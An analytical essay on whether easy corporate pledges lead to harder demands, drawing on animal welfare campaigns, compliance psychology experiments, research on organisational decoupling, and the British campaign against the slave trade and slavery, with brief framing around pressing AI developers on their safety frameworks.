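# Escalating from cheap commitments to costly constraints in corporate campaigns, and what it implies for demands on AI developers

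## The dispute over easy demands and hard ones

In a corporate campaign, outside groups use organised pressure and negotiation to make a company change a specific practice. These groups can be unions, environmental organisations, animal charities or shareholders, and their methods range from private meetings to protests, hostile advertising and boycotts. The change a campaign demands is called its ask. Campaigners disagree about how much to ask for, and in what order. Many begin with a change the company can easily make and demand an expensive one later. Others think winning the easy change first makes the expensive one harder to get.

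Animal advocates have argued over this at particular length, but people who want to restrain frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) now face the same choice. Several of these companies have published a safety framework, a policy listing the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Getting a company to publish such a policy is much easier than getting it to hold back a profitable model, and it is unclear whether the first makes the second more likely.

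### Cheap commitments and costly constraints

Suppose an animal charity asks a restaurant chain to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and the chain publicly pledges to do so within eight years. The charity later asks the chain to buy chicken meat from slower-growing breeds raised with more space and natural light. Animal groups in the United States and parts of Europe followed roughly this order, according to the EA Forum's *Corporate animal welfare campaigns*. They turned to meat chickens after the biggest egg buyers had pledged to go cage-free or legislators had banned cages. Their standard set of demands for meat chickens is called the Better Chicken Commitment.

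The egg pledge is a cheap commitment on the day the chain signs it. A cheap commitment is a promise that costs the company little to make or keep, such as publishing a policy or setting a distant target. The demand about meat chickens is for a costly constraint, a rule that makes the company give up money, speed or freedom of action. Slower-growing birds live longer, so they eat more feed and occupy a barn for longer, and the chain pays for this on one of its main menu items. But a cheap commitment can become a costly one, as the egg pledge does if the deadline arrives and somebody holds the chain to it.

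A chain that pledges to stop buying eggs from caged hens often doesn't follow through. It may leave the pledge on its website and keep buying the eggs, which is called decoupling (adopting a policy without changing practice). Or it may weaken or withdraw the pledge, which is called backsliding. A campaign cycle runs from the launch of an ask, through the company's promise, to the promise's fulfilment or abandonment, so the company signs partway through the cycle. An escalation ladder is a planned series of asks, or rungs, each harder for the company to meet than the last. The definition includes "planned" because almost any series of demands can look like a ladder in hindsight.

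The crudest way to decide how much to demand is to compare what compliance would cost the company with what it could lose in reputation and sales from a campaign. A company that cares only about money should concede any demand that costs less than resisting the campaign. Campaigners can rarely estimate either amount well, so they look for signs that an ask is winnable. *Better for Animals*, a 2025 evidence review by Animal Charity Evaluators, lists many of these signs. The target should be a large consumer-facing company in an industry that competes on reputation. The public should already care about the issue, and suppliers should have the equipment and knowledge to comply. If a few producers control most of the supply, they can coordinate to resist. The ask itself should be simple, tangible and easy to audit. An inspector can see whether a barn contains cages, but a bird's breed and growth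 rate are much less visible, so some advocates doubt that many companies will carry out the Better Chicken Commitment. *Better for Animals* acknowledges that much of this list rests on theory and expert opinion.

Adding elements to a demand increases the benefit if the campaign wins, but it also raises the company's costs and makes the demand harder to explain. Rival groups can cause the same problems when they ask for different things. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of cage-free work, credits part of that campaign's success to an agreement among most major farm animal groups to focus on one issue, which gave companies one clear request instead of several competing ones.

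### What each side claims

The stepping-stone claim is that winning an easy ask raises the chance of winning a harder one. In *The Ethical Case for Welfare Reform*, Coman-Hidy (2019) made this case for The Humane League, a US charity known for aggressive chicken campaigns, writing that "big social change is a journey of small, yet meaningful, incremental steps". He argued that once a company accepts that animals have needs it should meet for moral reasons, campaigners can always make a case for going further. Two years earlier, in Animal Charity Evaluators' *Conversation with David Coman-Hidy of The Humane League*, he had described corporate pledges as a bridge to legislation, because they remove companies' financial reasons to fight a law and advocates then get the law passed.

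The lock-in claim is that winning an easy ask lowers the chance of winning a harder one, by fixing a weak standard or easing the pressure. Gary Francione, a legal scholar who wants to abolish all use of animals, argues in Abolitionist Approach's *Why Welfare Reform Campaigns and Single-Issue Campaigns Necessarily Promote Animal Exploitation* that a campaign against battery cages needs the support of people who eat eggs, so it has to "play to the lowest level of the spectrum" or lose them. In Abolitionist Approach's *Welfare Reform Campaigns, Single-Issue Campaigns, and Animal Exploitation*, he adds that such a campaign can work only by presenting the "happy" eggs as morally acceptable. If he is right, campaigners win the easy ask by promoting a belief they will later have to change. He also objects, in Abolitionist Approach's *The Problem* (2013), that companies usually phase reforms in over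 a long period and sometimes never make them.

The dispute is partly moral, and evidence about the order of demands won't settle that part. Francione thinks promoting kinder exploitation is wrong even if it works. The two men also mean different things by "harder asks". Coman-Hidy usually means another reform, while Francione means the end of animal farming. Sentience Institute, a think tank that has catalogued the arguments on both sides, points out that the case for momentum is stronger for further welfare reforms than for reducing the number of animals people eat. An easy win could help campaigners win the next reform but do nothing to end animal farming, or even make that harder.

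### Six routes from one ask to the next

Managers who have signed one pledge may come to see their company as one that takes the issue seriously, and find it awkward to refuse the next request. They may equally feel that they have done their share. Sentience Institute lists the worry that companies will resist further reform after changes that improve their image a lot and cost them little, as easy commitments do. Firms also answer new campaigns by pointing to their existing good works, a response that *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, a study of activists' dealings with firms, lists alongside concessions. McDonnell, King and Soule argue in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* that firms under repeated attack become more receptive over time, because they respond defensively by adopting ways of managing social issues. But they attribute this change to repeated conflict, so an easy request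 that a company grants after one friendly meeting might not have the same effect.

**Sunk investment** can make the next demand cheaper to meet if the company can reuse the auditors, supplier records and new equipment it has already paid for. If it can't, the investment becomes a reason to resist, because the company won't want to scrap what it has just bought. In the restaurant example, little carries over apart from the habit of checking suppliers, because meat chickens cannot use the egg farm's housing. This route is also weakest when the first demand is easiest, because a company that spent nothing to meet it has no investment to build on.

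Early victories can build campaigners' capacity by bringing in volunteers, donors and allies and by teaching staff how to negotiate. Coman-Hidy told Animal Charity Evaluators that tactics would change but the need for people willing to do the work would not. A reputation for winning also helps. Most companies agree to animal welfare pledges without any public campaign, according to EA Forum, perhaps to avoid the bad publicity, and such a threat is more effective from a group that has carried one out. However, Faunalytics' *Nonhuman Animal Rights, Alternative Food Systems, And The Non-Profit Industrial Complex* summarises a critique that professional groups compromise their goals and become locked into reforming an industry they set out to dismantle.

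**Public attention.** A pledge may show people that others care and that change is possible, or it may persuade them that somebody has dealt with the problem. In *The Effects of Exposure to Information About Animal Welfare Reforms*, Harris and colleagues (2022) gave 1,520 Americans one of three short articles, on companies' cage-free pledges, the current use of battery cages, or traffic jams. People who read about the pledges supported further welfare reforms slightly more than those who read about traffic jams, by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less likely to believe that farmed animals are treated well, which is the opposite of what the complacency argument predicts. These results give the stepping-stone claim only limited support, because the article on battery cages raised support for further reforms at least as much without mentioning a pledge, and the pledge article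 did not significantly increase opposition to animal farming itself. Reading one short article is also different from seeing years of victory announcements, after which, Animal Charity Evaluators warns, the public and the press may tire of the subject.

In the first campaign for the meat-chicken standard, The Humane League spent five weeks pressing the catering company Aramark. Coman-Hidy told Animal Charity Evaluators that Compass Group, Aramark's largest competitor, made the same commitment within 30 minutes of Aramark agreeing. Such matching spreads whatever standard the first company accepted, however weak. Companies also match promises faster than they match spending. A firm that takes on a cost its competitors avoid can lose business to them, so it may insist on a competitor-contingent condition, a clause that makes its restraint depend on what its rivals do. Such a condition can reassure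 a company that is nervous about moving first, but it can also let a whole industry wait for someone else to start.

According to Coman-Hidy, a company that has promised to give up caged eggs has little reason to fight a law banning them, and he cites California's Proposition 12 as a law that followed corporate pledges. But *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) argues that firms can use modest self-regulation to head off stricter law. In its experiments, fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek tough regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

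Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, tested the public again with more than 2,800 participants and found much less evidence that voluntary corporate action reduces support for regulation. Telling people about Coca-Cola's plastic-waste pledges had no significant effect on their support for bottle-deposit laws. Telling them about Walmart's efforts on neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. The Walmart information seemed to have two opposing effects. Participants thought the company less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with more support, but they also thought the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with less. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test of a whole industry acting together, they found no effect in the full sample and a drop of less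 than 2 points among participants who passed a check on whether they had taken in the information.

So company promises probably do not reduce the general public's support for legislation by much. But Kim and colleagues did not test the activists who would have to campaign for a law or the officials who would have to write it. The lock-in claim is more plausible for those two groups.

### Opening with the larger ask

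Some negotiators would reverse the order by demanding the costly constraint first, expecting a refusal, and then settling for less. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique, and they call starting with a small request the foot-in-the-door technique. Sentience Institute considered both for persuading individuals to change their diets and could not say which has more impact.

In corporate campaigns, one reason to start high is that campaigners don't know the most a company would concede, so a group that opens with a small ask may get an immediate yes to much less than it could have had. A large opening demand also keeps the smaller concession from looking like the final goal, which answers some of Francione's worry. But if no supplier can meet the demand, the company can dismiss it as impossible and the campaigners as unserious. And if a group retreats every time, its targets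 learn to wait. Two groups can split the work, with one holding out for the large demand while the other negotiates the small one, but they then need to agree on which settlements to accept.

### Why order in time does not prove cause

People who see easy demands as stepping stones to harder ones often cite cases where one reform followed another. Sentience Institute, for instance, counts it as evidence of momentum that cage-free pledges in 2015 and 2016 were quickly followed by commitments on the killing of male chicks and on meat chickens. The first reform may have caused the later ones, but the same sequence would appear if growing public concern, new money or better-organised groups had caused all of them.

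Outside events can also reverse the apparent direction of influence between corporate pledges and law. Coman-Hidy describes pledges clearing the way for law. Philip Lymbery, who heads Compassion in World Farming, says in Faunalytics' *Investing In Power* that political momentum laid the groundwork for many of today's corporate advances. Both may be right about different places and years, but a list of dates would not show which account fits which case.

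Selection bias also complicates the evidence. A company that grants a first demand may have been more sympathetic or more exposed than its competitors from the start, and so more likely to grant the second anyway. Campaigners also tend to press a second demand where the first one went well. Groups that win a weak pledge and then lose interest don't usually write about their failure to demand more. Much of the evidence comes from campaigners and their funders, who have reasons to remember the sequences that worked. *Key Lessons From Social Movement History*, which draws advice for animal advocates from past movements, says that some of its recommendations have fairly weak support.

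Four questions make the cases easier to compare.

1. **Did the second demand follow?** If the charity never returns to the restaurant chain about meat chickens, the egg pledge was not a stepping stone to anything, however good it was for hens.
2. **Was it won?** A win here means that the company accepted the costlier ask, and not a diluted version under the same name.
3. **Was it carried out?** Decoupling and backsliding both show up at this point, often years after the campaigners have announced a victory.
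4. **What would have happened without the first?** This is the hardest to answer, and the two claims differ on nothing else. The best available comparison is usually a similar company, industry or country where campaigners skipped the easy ask or failed to win it. The comparison also has to count the years and money that the easy ask used up, since campaigners could have spent them on the hard one from the beginning.

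## Experiments on whether a small first step leads to a larger one

Since the 1960s, psychologists have run experiments in which they make a small request to some people but not others, then make a large request to everyone. The people who received only the large request show what would have happened without the small one. Almost all the participants were individuals deciding alone whether to do a favour for a stranger, which is very different from a company deciding whether to change its suppliers.

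### A small yes before a large request

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the two best-known experiments in 1966, in *Compliance Without Pressure*. In the first, a caller from a supposed consumer group telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked one group a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later he called again and asked to send five or six men to the house for two hours, free to go through the cupboards, to classify every household product. A second group had agreed to answer the soap questions but was never asked them, a third had only heard about the survey, and a control group received only the second call. Each group had 36 women.

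In the second experiment, the large request was to put a big, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn. About two weeks earlier, a different visitor had made a small request of most of the households, either to display a tiny sign or to sign a petition, supporting either safe driving or keeping California beautiful.

| What came before the large request | Agreed to the large request |
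|---|---|
| **Household search** | |
| Answered the soap questions | 52.8% |
| Agreed to answer, but never heard the questions | 33.3% |
| Only heard about the survey | 27.8% |
| Nothing | 22.2% |
| **Lawn sign** | |
| Request to display a small safe-driving sign | 76.0% |
| Request to sign a safe-driving petition | 47.8% |
| Request to display a small sign about California's beauty | 47.6% |
| Request to sign a petition about California's beauty | 47.4% |
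| Nothing | 16.7% |

The lawn-sign results support the stepping-stone claim, because the effect persisted when the visitor, task and cause changed. The household search results support it less. Women who had agreed to the survey without doing it were only slightly more willing to admit the search party than women who had received no earlier call (12 of 36 against 8 of 36, a gap that could easily be chance). A company that has signed a pledge due in eight years is in much the same position as those women, because it has agreed to act but so far done nothing.

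Later researchers found smaller effects. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), put the average correlation between a small first request and later agreement at 0.17, even under the best conditions. If half the participants agree to the large request, this means about 58% agree after a small request and 42% agree without one. The technique worked only for prosocial causes. In *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (2024), Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues pooled 37 results from studies in which both requests were for help of some kind, and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations, somewhat larger than the 1984 estimate. But half of these results came from samples of 74 people or fewer, and they could not rule out that unpublished failures had inflated the average.

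*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct replication, in Poland and Ukraine, of Freedman and Fraser's work. The technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and it had no significant effect in either country in 2013. According to the paper, nobody else has obtained an effect as large as the original one. A small first request probably makes individuals modestly more likely to grant a larger one, and the size of the effect seems to depend on the place and the decade.

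### Self-perception and consistency

One explanation, known as self-perception theory, is that people learn what they are like partly by watching what they do. Someone who has answered a stranger's questions concludes that she is a helpful person, which makes her more likely to help the next stranger. *To comply or not comply* (1975) tested this by telephone. Callers first asked some people to answer eight questions, which almost anyone would accept, and others to answer fifty, which almost anyone would refuse. A different public service organisation then asked both groups to answer thirty. The acceptance rate was 52% after the small request and 22% after the large one, compared with 33% among people who had received no earlier call. The lower rate after the large request suggests that refusing also affected how people saw themselves.

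Self-perception theory also implies that a more demanding first favour should leave a stronger impression, but *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* found no such pattern. Its results therefore don't suggest that campaigners can improve their chances of winning a second demand by making the first one harder.

People may also dislike contradicting their own past behaviour. The usual evidence for this discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, comes from experiments in which participants write an essay against their own opinion and then shift their opinion towards the essay. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* casts doubt on whether these experiments provide robust evidence for dissonance. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, reviewed six candidate processes, including conformity and resistance to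 feeling pushed, and argued that they work together. That may be right, but a theory that combines six processes is hard to extend to a new setting such as a boardroom.

According to *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, people feel committed by a first act when they believe they were free to refuse and had no reason beyond goodwill to do it. A restaurant chain that signs a pledge so that campaigners will stop running hostile ads has another strong reason. Its managers can attribute the pledge to pressure without concluding anything about the company's values. So if the effect carries over to companies, it should be stronger for friendly requests than for concessions won through pressure. By contrast, McDonnell, King and Soule argue that repeated conflict makes firms more receptive, but their argument does not depend on a change in anyone's self-image.

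### A refused large request before a small one

In a 1975 study by Robert Cialdini and colleagues, experimenters stopped students at Arizona State University and asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours.

Of the students asked only about the zoo trip, 17% agreed. Among students who had first refused to work as unpaid counsellors to young offenders for two years, 50% agreed. A third group heard the large request described but did not have to answer it, and 25% of them agreed to the trip, so the contrast between the two requests explains only a little of the difference.

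Cialdini's explanation is reciprocity. When a requester retreats from a large demand to a small one, the other person sees a concession and feels obliged to return it. In a second experiment, one person made the large request and another, who had conceded nothing, made the small one. Agreement fell to about one in ten, below the roughly one in three among students who heard only the small request. Reciprocity could also explain why people who refused to answer fifty questions for one organisation were then less willing to answer thirty for another.

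The door-in-the-face effect has held up better than the foot-in-the-door effect. In *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Oliver Genschow describes repeating the zoo experiment with 410 people at the University of Cologne and getting almost the same pattern. The effect is still small. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.14 with agreeing to a request, across 89 comparisons, and 0.08 with carrying it out, across 53.

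*Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* reports that opening with a large request and retreating to a smaller one worked only when the second request followed quickly, so the technique might help campaigners within one negotiation but probably not from one campaign cycle to the next. Reciprocity also doesn't support splitting the work between a demanding group and a moderate one, since the moderate group has not retreated from anything. A company may still settle with the moderate group because it fears the demanding one, but none of these experiments tested the effect of threats.

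### Whether good deeds license bad ones

Moral licensing is the opposite of the foot-in-the-door effect. A person who has done something good feels entitled to behave worse afterwards. This would give the lock-in claim a psychological basis, because a company could treat its first pledge as permission to do less later. In the study that made the idea famous, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (2001) let some participants reject openly prejudiced statements, and those participants were then more likely to express discriminatory preferences in an imaginary hiring decision.

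Monin and Miller's result has held up poorly in replication. Ferguson and colleagues note that a large multi-site project reproduced it, but with an effect of 0.15 standard deviations instead of the original 0.87. *Licensing via Credentials* (2024) reports another team's replication, which followed a plan that reviewers had approved in advance. The reviewing body, PCI RR, titled its recommendation *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*.

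In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) drew experiments at random from the licensing literature and repeated them online with samples two and a half times as large, giving 25 findings to compare. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but only 8% of the replications. Consistency, where one good act leads to another, rose from 4% to 20%. The other 72% of replications showed neither effect. The consistency results all concerned charitable giving or environmental behaviour, which are closer to what corporate campaigners ask for than cheating or prejudice are.

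Ferguson and colleagues found licensing only where the second act was plainly bad, such as cheating, and even that effect fell close to zero when they corrected for unpublished results. Where the second act was another good deed, and the study did not use the foot-in-the-door procedure, the first deed made almost no difference. A good deed alone does not seem to push people in either direction, which is a problem for both sides of the campaigners' dispute. The foot-in-the-door effect must therefore depend on something more specific, perhaps on both acts being responses to requests for help.

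Licensing may still apply to companies. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, pooled 115 experiments and compared those in which participants were watched with those in which they were not. After correcting for publication bias, they found a licensing effect of 0.51 standard deviations when participants were watched and none when they were not. Online replications usually leave participants unobserved, which could explain why so many failed. Companies make their pledges in public and want credit for them, so they are more like the observed participants. However, Ferguson and colleagues found no significant difference between studies in which the same audience saw both acts and studies in which a different audience saw each, although a reputation-based theory would predict one.

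The second reason is cost. Among the proposed conditions for licensing, Donnelly and colleagues list a 2012 finding that costless good deeds lead to licensing and costly ones to consistency. If that held for companies, cheap commitments would be the worst possible first step. But it is one finding in a literature where most findings have failed to replicate, and Donnelly and colleagues say it is poorly understood when each effect occurs.

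### Weak measures and support for strong ones

A first pledge can also weaken support for the later demand outside the company, if voters or officials decide that the problem is already being dealt with. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested a version of this with a weak measure, a nudge that would enrol households in a green energy plan unless they opted out, and a strong one, a carbon tax. Across six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking, introducing the nudge reduced support for the tax.

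Hagmann and colleagues think the nudge gives people false hope that society can solve the problem without paying much. When they told participants how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax and stayed as popular as before.

People's own small efforts can have the same effect. In *Household Behaviour Crowds Out Support for Climate Change Policy When Sufficient Progress Is Perceived* (2017), Seth Werfel ran survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident. He asked a random group to report what they had done to save energy. Reporting this made them less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the drop was larger among those who had done more.

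Neither experiment involved a company's promise. Studies of such promises have had mixed results. Malhotra and colleagues found weaker support for regulation, while Harris and colleagues found slightly stronger support for welfare reforms. The results conflict less than they appear to. Hagmann and colleagues presented a weak policy alongside a strong one, so participants could treat the weak one as a substitute. Harris and colleagues told readers about a pledge without offering it as an alternative to anything, and the news may mainly have reminded them that hens suffer in cages.

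When a small first step reduces support for a larger one, much of the reason seems to be that people believe the problem is nearly solved. That belief was the part of Kim and colleagues' Walmart result that lowered support, and it fits Werfel's finding that people who had done more reduced their support further. Campaigners could respond as Hagmann and colleagues did, by saying plainly how little the first step achieves. But they also want to announce a victory to their donors, and a company will be less willing to sign a pledge if the campaigners plan to call it trivial soon afterward.

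### From people to companies

The evidence so far comes from individuals deciding about their own behaviour and from citizens and officials giving opinions about policy. Companies differ from the first group in ways that ought to weaken the effects. The manager who signed the first pledge may have left by the time the second demand arrives, taking with her whatever she learned about herself by signing. Committee members share responsibility, so none of them need feel that refusing would be inconsistent. A negotiator who feels obliged to return a concession still has to justify the cost to shareholders, who received no concession themselves.

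Some evidence from banking supports the point about turnover. In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), Barry Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. Banks were more likely to write off bad loans after senior managers had left. The people who made the loans had apparently been more reluctant to admit the mistake than their successors were. A new chief executive may also feel less bound by a predecessor's promise about hens or AI safety.

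Companies, unlike individuals, also have written policies, budgets and staff whose job is to carry a policy out. Research on decoupling examines whether these help a company keep its promises. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt formal policies because outsiders expect them, and then shield everyday work from those policies. On this view, the gap between policy and practice is a way to satisfy critics while carrying on as before, rather than a lapse.

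*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), by James Westphal and Edward Zajac, examined large American companies that announced plans to buy back their own shares. Investors liked the announcements, but some of the companies then bought few shares or none. This was more common where the chief executive had power over the board, and where leaders had learned, from their own experience or from contacts at other firms, that a company could announce a policy without implementing it. A company that gets away with an empty pledge may therefore learn to make another, which is a form of lock-in that the laboratory experiments could not have detected.

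Whole industries can do the same. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, American chemical companies set up a programme of safety and environmental principles called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that its members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox blamed the lack of any real penalty for members that did nothing.

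Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen give a more hopeful account of the same gap in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013). They use "aspirational talk" for statements about social responsibility that a company does not yet live up to. They argue that such talk can change the company because a public ideal gives employees something to cite in internal arguments and gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. If critics punish every gap between words and deeds, companies may promise less. Their argument is theoretical and does not establish how often empty promises become real.

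Two case studies describe a small first step leading to a larger one. In *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (2012), Patrick Haack, Dennis Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for banks that finance large projects. They argue that banks which adopt such a standard for show can become trapped by their own public story and gradually come to take the standard seriously. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency had adopted a reform on paper, but its leaders ignored it. Newer staff believed in the reform, and as their numbers grew, the agency put it into practice. Turnover therefore strengthened this commitment, unlike the one at the Californian banks, which it weakened. The effect of turnover may depend largely on whether new staff were hired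 to do the promised work.

All this research on organisations is observational, so selection bias could explain some of the findings. None of the experiments here randomly assigned companies to receive an easy demand and then measured how they responded to a hard one. An animal charity could run such a test on several hundred mid-sized food companies by randomly choosing which receive the easy request first and which go straight to the expensive one, then counting which companies change their purchasing. The charity would have to approach some companies in what it believes is the wrong order and wait years for the results.

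## Ending the British slave trade before slavery, 1787 to 1838

The British campaign against slavery ran for about fifty years and moved from an easier demand to a harder one. Its organisers first asked Parliament to ban the slave trade, meaning the purchase of people in Africa and their shipment to the colonies. Sixteen years after winning the ban, they began a national campaign to free the people already enslaved. Unlike corporate campaigners, they targeted a legislature, although a boycott of slave-grown sugar also put pressure on commerce.

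### Why the committee left slavery out

Twelve men, most of them Quakers, formed a committee against the slave trade in London in May 1787. In June they needed a permanent name, so they had to decide whether they opposed slavery as well. Most of those present thought that asking to end both the trade and slavery would achieve neither. They also expected that ending either one would eventually end the other. If planters in the West Indies could no longer buy captives, they would have to keep alive the people they already held, by working and punishing them less and by encouraging marriage and childbirth. Planters who saw the advantage of this might then grant further rights, until their slaves were nearly free.

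The committee therefore chose the demand it thought it could win and enforce. Parliament clearly had the power to regulate British commerce, but many doubted that it could interfere inside colonies with their own legislatures. The navy and the customs service could stop ships, but nobody could check how an inland planter treated his workers. A ban on the trade also took nothing planters already owned, and it let the committee deny that it meant to free hundreds of thousands of people at once.

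Granville Sharp, who had spent two decades fighting in court for Black people held as slaves in England, was the only one of the ten members present to object. He said slavery was as much a crime against divine law as the trade was, and told his colleagues they were guilty before God for leaving out those already enslaved. He lost the argument, then worked for the narrower aim and served as the committee's nominal chairman for twenty years.

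The committee held to its decision in public. *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery* (Jones, 1998) describes how some newspapers and supporters assumed in early 1788 that the committee wanted emancipation too. The committee published advertisements denying this, and in its report that August it stated that even a gradual abolition of slavery "never formed any part of the plan of this society". Thomas Clarkson, its travelling organiser, remained convinced that a campaign against slavery would have failed for years, if not for ever. He may have been right, but the committee had also promised its supporters that the campaign would end with the trade.

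### Twenty years to a ban on the trade

The Commons received about two hundred petitions in 1788, and more than half asked for an end to the trade. Jones gives much of the credit to abolitionists in Manchester, who had fewer contacts than the London committee and so had to appeal more widely. They advertised their petition in newspapers across the country, wrote to the mayors of the main towns, and invited ordinary inhabitants to sign. The London committee soon copied all of these methods.

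Parliament answered with an inquiry and a small reform. Sir William Dolben's Act of 1788 limited the number of captives a ship could carry for its tonnage, which Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* describes as an attempt to improve the trade rather than end it. The committee worried that regulating the trade would imply it was acceptable if properly run. James Currie, an abolitionist in Liverpool, feared that the bill would divert public enthusiasm that might otherwise have ended the trade entirely. His fear had some basis in Wakefield, where petitioners had asked Parliament to regulate the trade and abolish it in due time, and did not petition again after Dolben's Act. But the national response to the next appeal was several times larger.

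Planters, merchants and shipowners also petitioned, as UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament* notes, and at first their timing was better. In one month in the spring of 1789, the Commons received 32 petitions from their side and one for abolition. In 1791 the Commons rejected a motion by William Wilberforce, the campaign's leader in Parliament, to introduce a bill against the trade. The committee responded by circulating a summary of the evidence, and many readers gave up sugar. The abolitionists estimated that 300,000 people joined this boycott. Over 500 petitions followed in 1792, with more than 400,000 names according to It Wisnae Us' *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade*.

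On 2 April 1792 the home secretary, Henry Dundas, presented Edinburgh's petition for abolition, as the printed *Debate on a Motion for the Abolition of the Slave-Trade* records. He then proposed adding "gradually" to Wilberforce's new motion. The Commons passed the amended version by 230 votes to 85 and later set 1796 as the end date, but the Lords put off a decision and the trade continued.

The "gradual" resolution was an easy commitment to make. It let 230 members vote for abolition without requiring anyone to give anything up, and four years later nobody had to keep the promise. Dundas's amendment may not have caused the delay, though. The Commons had rejected an immediate ban the year before, and the Lords might have blocked one in 1792 as well. War with France and the slave revolution in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, then made many politicians suspicious of any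 popular cause. Wilberforce raised abolition again almost every year until 1799 and lost each time.

The campaign recovered with the help of the Foreign Slave Trade Act of 1806, which barred British subjects from supplying captives to foreign colonies and to those Britain had captured in the war. The act hardly mentioned humanitarian concerns, and its supporters could defend it as a way to stop helping Britain's enemies and commercial rivals. Yet it probably removed more than half of the British trade, which left fewer merchants with a reason to resist a full ban. In 1807 the Lords passed a full ban by 100 votes to 36, and the Commons by 283 to 16. No ship could leave a British port to collect slaves after 1 May 1807, and nobody could land them in a British colony after 1 March 1808.

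The 1807 Act was a costly constraint for the merchants who traded in captives. It cost planters much less, because they kept the people they had already enslaved.

### The lull after 1807

For the next fifteen years abolitionists worked mainly on enforcing the ban and persuading other countries to adopt it. Their new organisation, the African Institution, worked so closely with the government that it could use the diplomatic bags. Rival candidates in the Yorkshire election of 1807 competed to take credit for abolishing the trade, and Jones finds that they cared much more about who had passed the Act than about protecting it.

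The public still cared about the slave trade. When the peace treaty of 1814 allowed France to resume its own trade for five years, abolitionists gathered 861 petitions with about 755,000 signatures in roughly a month. But they demanded nothing new of Britain. In Liverpool, the plantation owner John Gladstone helped to raise the petition alongside the veteran abolitionist William Roscoe. Huzzey, in *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning*, calls this abolitionism "at its safest and most conservative", since even Caribbean slave-owners could support a curb on their French competitors. This is the best evidence for the lock-in claim in the British case, because the campaigners had more public support than ever before and their earlier victory had directed it towards a demand that no powerful group in Britain opposed.

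Meanwhile, the better treatment that the committee had predicted in 1787 did not come. The enslaved population of the British Caribbean fell from about 775,000 in 1807 to about 665,000 in 1834. Some decline was to be expected, because the population aged once ships stopped bringing young adults, but planters were supposed to offset it by keeping more people alive and healthy. Most planters kept working people as hard as before, especially on the sugar estates.

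The abolitionists could show this because of another reform that grew out of the ban. They suspected planters of smuggling in new captives, so they asked for a register of every enslaved person in each colony. The government imposed one on Trinidad in 1812. Wilberforce introduced a bill in 1815 to require registers everywhere, and the other colonies set up their own under that threat. The registers were meant to catch smugglers, but they also recorded births and deaths, and those figures helped turn abolitionists against slavery itself.

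### Amelioration, and Heyrick's case against it

The revival began in 1821 with a newcomer, James Cropper, a Liverpool merchant who traded with the East Indies. West Indian planters had asked Parliament to raise the duties on East Indian sugar. Cropper replied in the local press that slave labour could not compete with free labour without such protection, so equal duties would slowly end slavery. His opponents pointed out that he stood to profit. Jones argues that the planters' renewed strength prompted this revival more than horror at slavery did, and notes that they had more allies in the Parliament of 1820 than at any time in the previous fifteen years. So the victory of 1807 had not permanently weakened the planters.

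Older abolitionists joined Cropper, and in January 1823 they founded a society for the "mitigation and gradual abolition" of slavery. More than 150 petitions reached Parliament that spring. The government promised a programme of amelioration that included religious instruction, limits on punishment and an end to the flogging of women. It could impose these rules on colonies without an elected legislature, such as Trinidad. Elsewhere it could only recommend them, and most legislatures delayed or refused. Thousands of enslaved people in Demerara rebelled in August 1823, many believing that their masters were hiding an order from London to free them.

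The Leicester Quaker Elizabeth Heyrick argued in *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition* (1824) that the abolitionists had been too cautious for decades. Her pamphlet contains an early and unusually full version of the lock-in claim. She wrote that strong public feeling does not last, so the time to act is when people first learn how bad a practice is. Asking for gradual emancipation would give them time to get used to slavery and "beget a gradual indifference to emancipation itself". She thought slaveholders understood this and had encouraged the gradual plan for that reason.

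She also disputed the main practical argument for moderation, that a smaller demand meets less resistance. She observed that planters were just as furious about gradual emancipation as about immediate. The abolitionists had therefore made a concession for nothing in return, and risked "losing all by having asked too little". The plans before Parliament would also have freed only the children of the enslaved, leaving everyone who had already suffered to die in slavery. When planters asked for £64 million in compensation, she replied that the slaves had the first claim, for years of unpaid work.

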